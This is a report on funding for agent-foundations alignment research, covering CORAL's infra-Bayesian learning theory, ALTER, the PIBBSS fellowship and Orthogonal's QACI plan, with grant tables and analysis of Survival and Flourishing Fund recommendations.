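A typical theorem in this field compares the reward a learner earned with the reward it could have earned if it had known its environment from the start. The difference is the learner's regret. If the average regret per step shrinks toward zero, the learner eventually does about as well as an informed one. But the proof usually requires the true environment to be among the possibilities the learner considers. This is hard to arrange when the environment contains another agent of similar complexity, because each agent would need a complete model of the other. Researchers call this the "grain of truth" problem.

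Suppose a program guesses one bit a day, a 0 or a 1, and earns a point whenever it is right. On even days the bit is always 1. On odd days a second program, too complicated for the first to model, chooses the bit. An ordinary Bayesian learner considers only complete hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for every day's bit. All of its hypotheses are wrong about the odd days, so the usual theorems guarantee nothing about its score, even on the even days.

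Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. The program can consider the hypothesis "the bit is 1 on even days, and anything may happen on odd days". Mathematically, this is a set C of probability distributions μ, one for every way the odd days might go. The program then looks for the policy π whose expected score is highest in the worst case:

max over π of (min over μ in C of the expected score under π and μ)

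Any policy that solves this problem guesses 1 on even days, which earns at least one point every two days whatever the second program does. The program can start with many partial descriptions without knowing which is true, and the aim is to prove that it will learn to do at least as well as any true one guarantees. The guarantee depends on its assumptions, so it no longer applies if the even-day rule stops holding.

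Kosoy is also working on "traps", which are harmful events that cannot be undone. For example, a robot that learns by pressing every button cannot learn from pressing one that destroys it. The agenda also covers compositional learning, which is about how a learner can save data and computation when complicated patterns are built from simpler ones. Kosoy thinks this may help explain why deep learning generalizes so well, a question that also interests people who study existing models.

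The group publishes in mainstream venues. Appel presented a paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, and Kosoy's "Ambiguous Online Learning" was on the 2026 conference program. These papers give funders a sign of quality that many theory groups can't offer, though the referees judge the mathematics and not its usefulness for alignment. Mowshowitz recommends CORAL to donors with high confidence "even if the progress isn't what one might hope", but says he didn't have time to study the theory properly.

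### From MIRI's money to a British contract

Kosoy had several funders even while MIRI supported her. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists $100,000 for her to work on the agenda. *Agent Foundations*, a page from the training program MATS, where she was a mentor, describes her as a research associate at MIRI and a board member of ALTER. It is unclear how much MIRI paid her.

In the first half of 2024, as MIRI was moving away from mathematical research, a US project linked to ALTER hired Appel. Kosoy became an ALTER employee that year to work on a contract from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious, risky research. The contract shows how hard theory funding can be to trace. According to ALTER, it was with Ashgro, CORAL's American fiscal sponsor. ALTER was a subcontractor that employed Kosoy and provided a little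 of Manheim's time for management.

ARIA may have made a second award. The 2024 contract was part of its Safeguarded AI program, but ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Kosoy's agenda among 15 "opportunity seeds", which ARIA funds outside its programs with budgets of up to £500,000. ARIA does not give the amount for each seed.

According to Kosoy's undated Manifund page, CORAL spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from ARIA, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their shares directly to Kosoy. That year was probably around 2024, because MIRI's funding was ending then and ARIA's was beginning.

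She had created the page to raise about a year's costs for a third researcher, but it raised nothing. It also drew no comments, so perhaps few donors saw it. Hiring was another obstacle to growth. ALTER's first hire for the agenda had been less successful than it hoped, and Kosoy decided to give future researchers more guidance and to hire them only once they had concrete plans. Late in 2023, ALTER had a list of well over 100 people interested in mathematical alignment, but the lab still had only a handful of researchers.

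### How much of ALTER's early money paid for theory

The table shows ALTER's known grants through 2023. The amounts come mainly from the Effective Altruism Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*.

| Source | Amount | Reserved for theory? |
|---|---|---|
| SFF, first half of 2022 | $400,000 | Unclear |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | $320,000, mostly returned | At least partly |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $316,900 | Yes |
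| Additional 2023 recommendation | $23,000 | No |
| Effective Altruism Funds | More than $150,000 | Unclear |

After FTX went bankrupt, ALTER reached a settlement and returned the grant money it had not spent or committed. It kept about $107,000, roughly a third of the grant, which brings the total in the table to about $1 million. The Lightspeed money alone makes up 32% of that total. If ALTER spent all the FTX money it kept on theory, theory's share rises to 42%. The share could be higher still, because ALTER could also spend general support on mathematics.

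The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists the whole 2023 recommendation of $339,900 as general support from Lightspeed. ALTER instead reports $316,900 from Lightspeed for learning theory and $23,000 from SFF, mainly for general expenses. ALTER had to follow the conditions on the money, so its account is probably more reliable. By that account, 93% of the recommendation was for learning theory.

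Because of the conditions, ALTER could not spend its substantial Lightspeed grant on other work, whereas MIRI could use its general donations as it chose. ALTER's core work was still not fully funded for 2024, and it took on consulting for RAND, an American research organization, to help cover its costs.

ALTER also supported the agenda with a prize competition, which was still running in mid-2023. Its later AI Safety Research Prize is open to any AI safety research done in Israel, so theorists compete for it with other safety researchers.

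### Why CORAL separated

Kosoy's team separated from ALTER over about 18 months. Late in 2023, ALTER announced an independent program in the United States, sponsored by Ashgro, to pay for learning theory research outside Israel. The program hired the mathematician Gergely Szucs with money promised from the donor lottery for a new researcher after the FTX grant fell through. In mid-2024, ALTER called the program its "sister-project" and planned to split it off more fully. By July 2025, ALTER was describing Kosoy's team as a separate organization, though it still helped with administration (ALTER, 2025). Szucs left around the same time for work unrelated to mathematics or alignment.

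ALTER does not give one reason for the split. The practical reason is probably that an American charity can more easily employ researchers abroad and receive grants for them. ALTER also had trouble receiving grants through Israeli banks, although it had mostly solved this by mid-2023.

Funders gave the two groups another reason to stay apart. In its 2024 round, SFF gave ALTER a small Speculation Grant but recommended no further funding. One evaluator told ALTER that organizations with several priorities were harder to judge, and another said that Israel was not a priority country. ALTER objected that its policy work is almost entirely international. The separation was already well under way, but the first evaluator's comment suggests that a mathematician applying together with a policy group and a salt campaign would have been at a disadvantage. The next year, Open Philanthropy and two SFF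 Speculation grantors funded ALTER on the condition that it spend the money on AI policy, so ALTER could not have used those grants to pay for Kosoy's mathematics.

### SFF's 2025 recommendations

ALTER and CORAL applied separately to SFF in 2025. SFF recommended $140,000 for CORAL, of which $71,000 came from the Freedom Track, $47,000 from the Main Track and $22,000 from the synthetic mean. It recommended $82,000 for ALTER, all from the Freedom Track. CORAL therefore had support from a wider group of evaluators. At its reported rate of spending, the $140,000 would last only about four months.

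ALTER had already received $60,000 of the recommended amount as a Speculation Grant. The other $22,000 was a pledge to match donations dollar for dollar, with a deadline of 31 March 2026. In its end-of-year update, ALTER (2025) was still looking for those donations.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation of an extra $15 million, nearly all of ALTER's additional $260,000 came from the last $10 million. An extra $5 million would have brought it only $10,000, or 0.2% of that sum. At least one Recommender must have thought ALTER could make good use of far more than it got, but preferred to fund many other applicants first. The jump may also be partly due to the method, because the fund used a different rule to divide the last $10 million among the Recommenders.

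The $260,000 was neither granted nor promised, and it is not evidence of unmet demand for agent foundations, because by 2025 ALTER was mainly a policy organization and CORAL was applying for its own money. SFF's list included applicants whose additional recommendation was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of their original request. CORAL is not on the list, so it would have received little or nothing more. This is a little surprising, since Mowshowitz thought CORAL could plausibly use between $250,000 and $2 million, and put ALTER's needs below $250,000. However, he was advising outside donors, and he was only one of twelve Recommenders.

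### Size and runway in 2026

CORAL remains very small. Its Manifund page lists only Kosoy and Appel as the team, and its latest known spending is $400,000 a year. ALTER reported in mid-2026 that CORAL had funding from "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027, including for Kosoy's salary, which ALTER still pays. At $400,000 a year, CORAL would spend about $600,000 in the 18 months from mid-2026, more than four times SFF's 2025 recommendation.

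AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models and funds safety research. It runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by ARIA and others that had £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 grants. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants competed for the grants and that the winning projects include work in mathematics and learning theory. CORAL's grant may be one of the 60, but the announcement describes only three of them.

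Open Philanthropy's support is more surprising, because it firmly discouraged most conceptual proposals in its 2025 call. CORAL may have benefited from working in an established academic field, and its research on why learning algorithms generalize is close to the one kind of theory Open Philanthropy welcomed in that call. Unlike most of the independent researchers on SFF's list, CORAL has found institutional funders other than Jaan Tallinn.

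ALTER's prospects have improved as well. In December 2024 it had "minimal runway", and almost all its expected income for 2025 came from the RAND and ARIA contracts. The RAND work has since ended, but by mid-2026 ALTER had tentative funding until the end of 2028, mainly from Coefficient Giving and SFF matching grants. Some of those grants were not final, and ALTER wanted more money to hire staff to work on policy for AI-related biological risks and international standards. ALTER gives no budget or staff numbers, but most of the work it reports is Manheim's own.

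## PIBBSS: a fellowship that attracted institutional money

PIBBSS does only some theory, but it has attracted much more institutional funding than CORAL, one of the few theory groups to have any. PIBBSS brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy into AI safety, mostly through three-month fellowships. In 2025 Open Philanthropy awarded it $1,686,290, slightly more than SFF recommended that year for all seven agent foundations projects combined. The grant came from a budget for training people, so Open Philanthropy didn't have to decide whether a particular theory was right before approving the money.

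### A fellowship for people from other fields

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded the group in 2021, hoping that research on intelligent behavior in nature would offer insights into AI risks. The first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. By PIBBSS's rough count, five fellows came from philosophy, eight from neuroscience or complex systems, and three from biology.

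Each fellow works on a project with a mentor who does AI safety research. Most fellows have a PhD or are working on one, and a few are professors. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law, used his 2023 fellowship to study how tort law could make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks.

Since January 2024 PIBBSS has also supported "affiliates", who stay longer than fellows. Its Manifund fundraising page, *PIBBSS affiliate program funding 6 months 6 affiliates or more*, lists the cost of an affiliate as about $50,000 for six months and the cost of an extra fellow as about $30,000 for three. One of the first affiliates was Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who works on computational mechanics. According to this theory, an ideal predictor of a sequence produced by a hidden process must track how likely each hidden state is at every step. Shai and his colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind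 language models, on such sequences and found these probabilities laid out as a geometric pattern in the networks' internal activity. He later founded Simplex, one of the borderline cases in SFF's 2024 round.

The group now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and keeps the name PIBBSS for the fellowship. In 2023 it received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) through Epistea, a Czech association that acted as its fiscal sponsor. By 2025 SFF listed Principles of Intelligence itself as the receiving charity.

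### How much of the work is agent foundations

Agent foundations has been a small part of the program, and its share probably shrank between 2022 and 2024. An earlier fellow, Martín Soto, worked on decision theory with Abram Demski, who gave Soto a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment. In October 2023 PIBBSS held a workshop called "Agent Foundations for AI Alignment".

The next summer's cohort mostly did other things. PIBBSS describes 12 projects from 2024, which divide roughly as follows.

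| Main subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 6 | How cooperation evolves among interacting models |
| Other theory | 3 | The statistics of how neural networks learn |
| Agent foundations | 2 | Cause and effect between levels of abstraction |
| Journalism | 1 | A reporter's background research on AI safety |

Magdalena Wache did the project on abstraction. In the other agent foundations project, Mateusz Bagiński examined the basic concepts people use to think about minds that pursue goals. He reportedly got a separate $18,000 Speculation Grant for this work in SFF's 2024 round.

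PIBBSS itself reported more work on present-day systems than in 2023 and planned a better balance between technical and theoretical projects for 2025. The shift was partly deliberate, because in the second half of 2023 it had begun to favor more concrete research directions based on its own views of what was promising.

On its Manifund page, PIBBSS agrees with MIRI, Kosoy and Wentworth that people will need new scientific concepts to make superintelligent AI safe. Unlike them, it thinks well-chosen experiments on current models can help researchers find those concepts. It also criticizes much of the work on current models. For example, it considers tests of behavior insufficient and thinks interpretability researchers do too little to rule out chance patterns. Much of the work it supports is therefore theoretical in a broad sense but is not agent foundations.

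### Funding from 2022 to 2025

The table lists the grants and pledges with known amounts.

| Date | Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Unclear | $305,000 | Fellowship grant |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Fellowship grant |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF | $186,000 | General support |
| 2024 | SFF | $240,000, reportedly | Speculation Grant |
| 2024 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | $25,000 | Donation |
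| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,686,290 | Three fellowship grants |
| 2025 | SFF | $20,000 | Speculation Grant |
| 2025 | SFF | Up to $994,000 | Matching pledge |

The first entry comes from Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*, which collects grant records. Open Philanthropy confirms the 2023 grant. For the largest entry, Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) gives the total of the three grants but not their individual sizes. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Its award date of April 2025 is more reliable than Longterm Wiki's May date because it comes from the funder's own record.

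The 2024 Speculation Grant is the least certain entry, because SFF's published table for that round does not include PIBBSS. The Recommenders reportedly settled on only $49,000, all from the Main Track, so the full round would have added nothing to the grant. A year later, SFF recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, with $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track. Only MIRI received as much from the Freedom Track. The panel had changed since the previous round, and PIBBSS had gained at least one strong supporter on it.

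PIBBSS also thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Cooperative AI Fund and the Foresight Institute for supporting its 2024 fellowship, but did not publish the amounts. Excluding those amounts and the matching pledge, the grants in the table total about $2.7 million, of which Open Philanthropy supplied at least 71%.

PIBBSS was short of money before 2025. It dropped the closing retreat from the 2024 fellowship to save money, and it would not open applications for the next fellowship until it had confirmed funding. In an undated appeal to donors, PIBBSS wrote that it had about six months of runway left and could use $3 million or more over the next 18 months. Its Manifund page gives a budget for that sum, with seven technical staff and a fellowship of 20 people. A minimal version, with four technical staff and ten fellows, would cost $1.2 million for a year.

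Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants are larger than the minimal budget, but they are for the fellowship, so PIBBSS may not be able to spend them on affiliates. Even after those grants, Gavin Leech, a Manifund donor who once volunteered on PIBBSS's admissions team, wrote that the group usually had less than a year of runway, even though its strategy depended on occasional big successes.

### A pledge of nearly a million dollars

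Almost all of SFF's 2025 recommendation for PIBBSS was matching funding. Jaan Tallinn would match outside donations raised by 30 June 2026 dollar for dollar, up to $994,000.

This was largely PIBBSS's choice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants tell SFF how much they want as an ordinary grant before any matching begins. Under those rules, the published figures imply that PIBBSS asked for no more than $20,000 as an ordinary grant. It took on most of the risk in return for the extra weight SFF's algorithm gives to matching pledges.

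Neither PIBBSS nor SFF appears to have announced how much of the match PIBBSS claimed. Leech commented around early 2026 that the match was still open. PIBBSS could have claimed part of it, since SFF matches whatever an organization raises, as long as the match comes to at least $10,000 in a quarter. MIRI needed about 350 donors, a bestselling book and a last-minute rush to secure $1.6 million. PIBBSS needed 62% as much and had several more months, but it had a much smaller public following.

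PIBBSS may not have needed many small donors, though. Money from foundations counts toward the match if it arrives after SFF announces the pledge, even if the foundation promised it earlier. If Open Philanthropy paid some of its 2025 award in later installments, Tallinn could have matched those payments without any new donor. PIBBSS could have ruled this out by excluding Open Philanthropy from the match in its application.

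### Ryan Kidd's donation

Kidd is a co-director of MATS, the training program where Kosoy was a mentor. He gave PIBBSS $25,000 as a Manifund "regrantor", someone who decides where to give a budget of other people's money. This was the minimum the project needed to go ahead on Manifund, and he wanted to give other donors time to consider it.

Kidd thought that PIBBSS mainly supported basic research that was unlikely to succeed but could be critical if the future turns out badly, for example if people plan to build an AI system good enough to take over alignment research and the plan fails. As an overall strategy, he preferred MATS's mixture of about half basic and half applied research. But AI companies and MATS were already covering the applied side, and the large funders had moved away from agent foundations, so he saw more value in another group that backed unusual ideas.

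He also hoped PIBBSS would train "Connectors", researchers who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. Few employers seek them, but Kidd thought those who succeed often found organizations. He estimated that Connectors need 12 to 24 months to develop, far longer than MATS's ten weeks and optional four-month extension. PIBBSS's three-month fellowship is also too short. The affiliate program comes closer to what he described, and Shai fits his description of a Connector well.

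Kidd had not examined how PIBBSS selected applicants and was not sure that it did this as well as it could. MATS had found selection hard, and choosing a portfolio of speculative research seemed harder still. He urged PIBBSS to publish its methods for choosing people and research topics so that others could criticize them. PIBBSS (2026) describes a written application followed by interviews in which the applicant develops a proposal and finds a mentor. It gives no criteria for choosing between two promising but very different proposals, which was the harder part of Kidd's concern.

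He also worried that PIBBSS might be turning toward mainstream interpretability. He thought this could bring in more money but would be a mistake, because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". Half of the 2024 projects were about language models, which gives his worry some support. He admitted that he did not know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, so his donation is better evidence of his trust in the organization than of the quality of its theory. He thought the donation made only a small difference to a group with such a large budget.

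### Why a training budget could pay for theory

Open Philanthropy made its 2025 grants from its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building budget, which is for increasing the number and skills of people who work on such risks. Its 2023 grant came from a similar budget for growing the community. The grants in both years were for "a summer research fellowship for academics", which PIBBSS has called "centrally a talent intervention".

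A grantmaker can assess a fellowship by whether good researchers apply and stay in the field, without having to judge whether a particular theory will matter, as they would when funding a theorist directly. PIBBSS has more than 73 alumni, some of them at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and universities. In 2024, six of eight mentors rated their fellow's results at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. These figures come from PIBBSS and don't show what the fellows would have done without it, but a grantmaker can understand them without knowing the mathematics.

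The funder also does not have to approve each project. Open Philanthropy funds other fellowships this way, including one at the University of Chicago. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) records two grants totaling $380,800 for students' independent projects on AI and other existential risks. At PIBBSS, the staff, mentors and fellows choose the topics together. A fellow could therefore study decision theory with Open Philanthropy's money in 2025, when Open Philanthropy was discouraging most applications for conceptual research.

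A modest amount of theory funding arrives by this route. If the 2025 grants supported the same mix of projects as the 2024 fellowship, about one-sixth, or $281,000, went to agent foundations. That is a little more than SFF recommended for AFFINE in 2025.

PIBBSS's turn toward experiments may also have helped it raise money. Open Philanthropy had supported the fellowship before most of that change, which suggests that the training itself appealed to the funder. But Open Philanthropy's 2025 award was seven times as large as its 2023 grant, and it has not explained the increase.

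A fellowship also cannot replace a research grant. It can introduce a mathematician to agent foundations and pay for a first summer of work, but someone else has to fund the following years, when a theorist is more likely to produce something important.

### The programs of 2026

One of PIBBSS's newer programs, a six-week residency in applied mathematics and alignment, tries to deal with this problem. PIBBSS ran it with Iliad, which organizes research programs in technical alignment. According to *PIBBSS* (2025), participants were meant to raise philanthropic money afterwards, either to start new research groups or to support other projects. They would have to raise it from the same small set of donors as other theorists.

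Iliad's *Announcement* describes two successors to the residency: an intensive course and a three-month fellowship, run with PrincInt in London from June to August 2026. PIBBSS also held its own summer fellowship in London that year. Kosoy, one of the mentors, said she might offer exceptional fellows a further paid fellowship at CORAL if she had the funds.

PIBBSS scheduled its first winter fellowship for November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town, South Africa. It planned for about 20 researchers, mainly PhD holders and PhD students, in fields from mathematics and ecology to linguistics. Fellows receive $3,000 a month plus housing, a return flight and meals on workdays. Three months of stipends for 20 people come to $180,000. PIBBSS's Manifund page lists $30,000 per fellow, and at that rate the whole cohort would cost about $600,000.

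## Orthogonal: large grants in 2023 and little visible since

Orthogonal is a small European nonprofit that Tamsin Leake founded in 2023 to pursue one plan for aligning superintelligent AI. It needed a funder willing to back that plan, whereas PIBBSS could appeal to funders who had no opinion on any particular theory. In its first year, Orthogonal was due $713,000 from Jaan Tallinn, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025 for any of the seven agent foundations projects. There is little public evidence of new funding since 2023, or of research after 2024.

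In the founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". Leake already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and several other researchers intended to work full time. Orthogonal also hoped to run a fellowship if it could raise enough money.

### A goal written entirely in mathematics

Orthogonal's plan, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), would give an AI a goal that depends on what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time.

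1. Mara's computer creates a large file of random data, the "question". Some time later she saves a second file, the "answer". The random data doesn't ask her anything. The two files simply mark the start and end of a stretch of her life.
2. A mathematical expression describes what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a real request, such as "return a good scoring of actions".
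3. In this imagined history, Mara works on the request. If she needs longer, her answer can be a formula that refers to another interval, which begins with her notes from the first. She can repeat this as often as she likes.
4. Her final answer gives a score to every action the AI could take. The AI's only goal is to choose an action with a high score.

The AI would have to estimate Mara's answer, because computing it exactly would mean computing the history of the universe up to that day. Leake points out in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* that people can already roughly guess what someone they know is thinking. An AI more intelligent than people should be able to guess at least as well.

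The file is random so that it can be identified mathematically. "Diamond" and "happiness" are hard to define in terms of physics, but a long random string is very unlikely to occur twice by chance. Leake and Persson describe how to find the file in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. They consider every universe that a computer could generate and give more weight to simpler ones. Within each universe they look for pairs of programs. One program separates a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with a different file. They give more weight to simple, fast pairs and to replacements that leave the world's past almost unchanged.

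Each way of locating the files is a hypothesis h with a weight w(h). If Mara's answer under that hypothesis gives action a the score s_h(a), then, leaving out some details:

total score of a = sum over all h of w(h) × s_h(a)

Suppose there are two hypotheses, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Action A scores 0.8 under the first and 0 under the second, while action B scores 0.6 under both. A's total is 0.56 and B's is 0.6, so the AI should choose B, even though A is better under the more likely hypothesis.

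Large parts of the plan are missing. Leake and Persson assume an AI that already does its best to find a high-scoring action, but they do not explain how to build one. They also need a signature for answers, one that people can compute but the AI cannot. They list the properties it must have and suggest that it might require a quantum computer, but they do not say how to create it.

In the dialogue, Leake proposes keeping the AI in strict isolation, letting it produce a single action, and then carrying it out. The action would almost certainly be to build and launch a better AI, so people would have little chance to correct a mistake in the first one.

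### Why Leake thought other approaches would fail

*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, which Leake published in May 2023 under the name carado, gives the main argument. An AI's concepts change as it learns, so a goal that relies on them can change too. For example, an AI with the goal of protecting humans might revise its idea of what a human is and end up protecting something else. A goal made entirely of mathematics would keep its meaning even if the AI rebuilt itself.

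Leake also expected progress on current AI to eventually produce systems with strong goals that nobody had chosen. Researchers would therefore have to design the goal first and build the AI around it. On this view, most work on language models is a distraction, and publishing research on how to control what happens inside them does more harm than good.

The success of language models did not change Leake's mind. According to the dialogue, an AI that pursued goals effectively would kill everyone soon after somebody published how to build it, so people can only find themselves in worlds where this has not happened. One reader objected that this was an unverifiable claim about other worlds. Even if Leake is right, the argument only removes a reason for thinking such AI is far away, without showing that it is near or that QACI would work.

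Leake did not expect the plan to save most possible futures, or perhaps even 10% of them. The case for funding it was that other approaches were even less likely to succeed.

Another reader doubted that any formula could capture morality, because moral judgment relies on recognizing situations in ways that simple mathematics cannot express. QACI partly avoids this problem because its formula describes a person, who makes the moral judgments. But the result depends on her judgment staying sound through an enormous number of imagined intervals, with no one else to correct her.

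A third reader wanted Orthogonal to try its approach on easier problems first, such as designing an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. Orthogonal replied that this was harder, because the designers would need a definition of a diamond that still worked if the AI's understanding of physics changed. It had also changed QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds, so that a weaker AI might at least give people useful written advice. These answers are reasonable, but they gave funders no early result to check.

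### Lightspeed Grants

Most of Orthogonal's funding came from Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone Infrastructure ran alongside SFF's second round of 2023, mainly with Tallinn's money. According to Lightspeed's launch announcement, about five evaluators would judge the applications. Lightcone and the funders chose them for their general reasoning ability and their connections to applicants or to people who could vouch for applicants. Those connections probably helped Orthogonal, since Leake was already publishing on LessWrong, the forum Lightcone runs.

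Orthogonal's $493,000 was the largest Lightspeed recommendation in SFF's table, at about 5% of the programme's total. The next largest was $472,577 for FAR AI, which does many kinds of alignment research.

Lightspeed divided its recommendations into two tranches. More than 20 recipients appeared only in the second, including one safety researcher with $191,000. Lightcone obtained more money after making its first decisions and reversed some of its rejections, which probably explains many of these late additions.

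The programme has not run again. Lightcone estimated that the 2023 round took about eight months of staff time and that repeating it would require roughly $500,000 a year for operations. Lightcone had trouble raising money for this kind of work. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* lists $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, but only a final "exit grant" of $370,000 for everything else Lightcone did. Lightcone also said that a lawsuit by FTX had made it harder to distribute millions of dollars.

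### How to read the grant table

Orthogonal's row in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) 2023 table is easy to misread because it has two figures for each source: $493,000 from Lightspeed, with $438,000 in parentheses, and $0 from SFF's own round, with $275,000 in parentheses.

The $493,000 consists of a first Lightspeed tranche of $438,000 and a second of $55,000. The $275,000 is a Speculation Grant. According to a footnote to the $493,000, the Speculation Grant replaces the second tranche and anything from SFF's main round, but not the first tranche. Orthogonal was therefore meant to receive $438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000.

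The correct total is $713,000. Adding the two most prominent figures gives $768,000, which is $55,000 too much, while the Lightspeed total alone, $493,000, leaves out $220,000. The same rule gives a very different result for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, because all its Lightspeed money was in the second tranche.

| Recipient | First tranche | Second tranche | Speculation Grant | Meant to receive |
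|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $55,000 | $275,000 | $713,000 |
| Wytham Abbey | $0 | $76,000 | $275,000 | $275,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $56,000 | None | $266,000 |

The $713,000 is the intended total, which may differ from the amount paid. The table lists the purpose as general support and the receiving charity as Ashgro, which is also the fiscal sponsor of CORAL and AFFINE. Ashgro handles staff administration for its projects, so Orthogonal could begin with large grants before it had administrative staff.

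At $200,000 a year per researcher, the full sum would have supported two people for about 21 months. Orthogonal may have paid less, but it had hoped to employ more than two people.

### What is known after 2023

Orthogonal does not appear in SFF's tables for 2024 or 2025, and it is not known whether it applied. It may have had enough money left or received only a Speculation Grant.

Mowshowitz recommended Orthogonal to donors in 2025, but his list includes some organizations that did not apply to SFF in either year, so it does not show that Orthogonal applied. He was a Recommender in both rounds and liked the group, so an application would have had at least one sympathetic reader. This is only a weak reason to think Orthogonal did not apply, because he had many other applicants to choose from.

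Mowshowitz also says he has funded Orthogonal in the past, but gives no date or amount. Orthogonal did not exist when he first served as a Recommender in 2021, and it is missing from the tables for his two later rounds, so his support probably came some other way, perhaps as a Speculation Grant or a personal gift. If it was a Speculation Grant, it could be the $275,000 already counted.

Other known support is small or has no published amount. Leake received the Long-Term Future Fund grant before Orthogonal began. Orthogonal's donation page, Leake's *Orthogonal*, names two donors but not the amounts they gave. A table in *GiveWell for AI Safety* lists the group as seeking public donations and having fewer than ten full-time staff. It lists no page for the group on Manifund, where several other theorists raise money.

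Orthogonal has not published staff numbers by year. Leake and Julia Persson worked on the formal version of QACI, and someone using the name "mesaoptimizer" helped with the write-up. Leake has used the title "co-founder and head of research", so there was probably at least one other founder. It is unclear how many of the researchers who planned to join in 2023 did so, or whether the fellowship took place.

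QACI still had some public output in 2024, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), which separately lists agendas with no output that year and agendas known to be inactive. The review is based on only about an hour of work per entry.

It is harder to tell what happened later because Orthogonal never relied on the usual forums. Leake's index of posts, *the QACI alignment plan*, explains that the research appears mainly on Orthogonal's own website, with discussion on its Discord server. Leake also thought some results would be dangerous to publish, especially any that explained how to build a powerful goal-seeking AI. If Orthogonal had made progress on that missing part of its plan, it would probably not have announced it.

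The donation page was still online in March 2026, with almost the same text as the 2023 announcement, including the promise of progress within "months to years". One of the few changes was that Orthogonal now preferred "locked" posts to "unlisted" ones, which anyone with the link can read. A page like this can stay online long after a group stops working, so it is unclear whether Orthogonal is active in 2026.

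### Mowshowitz's recommendation and the criticism

Mowshowitz calls Orthogonal "a long shot worth trying". He has high confidence in recommending it and thinks it could use between $250,000 and $2 million. But he adds that his sources "are not as enthusiastic as they once were". He does not name them or explain what changed.

He supports Orthogonal mainly because only a handful of groups are attempting work that he thinks has any chance of succeeding. A donor can accept this reason without believing that QACI is likely to work. He also worries in general about theorists whose papers nobody reads and whose results change nobody's actions. This is a particular concern with Orthogonal because it prefers restricted posts.

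Leake and Persson warn that their formula might locate the wrong copy of the question file, a serious weakness. Another intelligent being in one of the possible universes could create the same file, control the answer, and so choose the AI's goal. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by favoring the match closest in time to the data that identifies the real file. Leake remained concerned about such failures and was not sure that a more elaborate version would help much.

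Readers' comments on the mathematics have been less useful. One reader objected to how Leake and Persson define probability distributions. Someone replied to ask what the reader meant, and the exchange turned up no error. Another reader made flashcards for studying the post and reported that someone had found them easier to understand than the post itself.

A former follower of Orthogonal was much harsher in an online discussion, accusing the group of being confused about basic mathematics, including expected value. Another participant replied that Orthogonal had since improved and that its unusual notation made the work hard to follow. Neither cited a specific passage, and Orthogonal did not respond in that discussion. The accusation is hard to reconcile with the published formula, which weights each possible score by how plausible the hypothesis is, much as an expected value does.

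A funder would learn more by paying a few mathematicians to read the work closely, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers read MIRI's in 2016. No such review of QACI appears to be public.

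## Explanations for the small share of money going to theory

In 2025, agent foundations got about 5% of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended, and a much smaller share elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of SFF's recommendations as AI grants, so agent foundations got just under 6% of those. Coefficient Giving gave roughly $400 million to AI safety that year. The same share of that would have been $23 million, but its known support for agent foundations, through CORAL and the PIBBSS fellowship, probably came to less than $1 million.

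People in the field blame the preferences of large funders, theorists' loss of hope, weak results, and forecasts that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Theory's share also fell because total funding grew. Most of the evidence points to the largest funder's preference for research with a visible connection to existing models. In 2026, however, that funder promised up to $160 million to a new organization that does both theory and experiments and now has an agent foundations team.

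### The largest funder's choices

When Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024, one of his reasons was that the large funders had moved away from agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's record supports this view. It made no large grant to MIRI after 2020, and it discouraged most conceptual proposals in its 2025 funding call.

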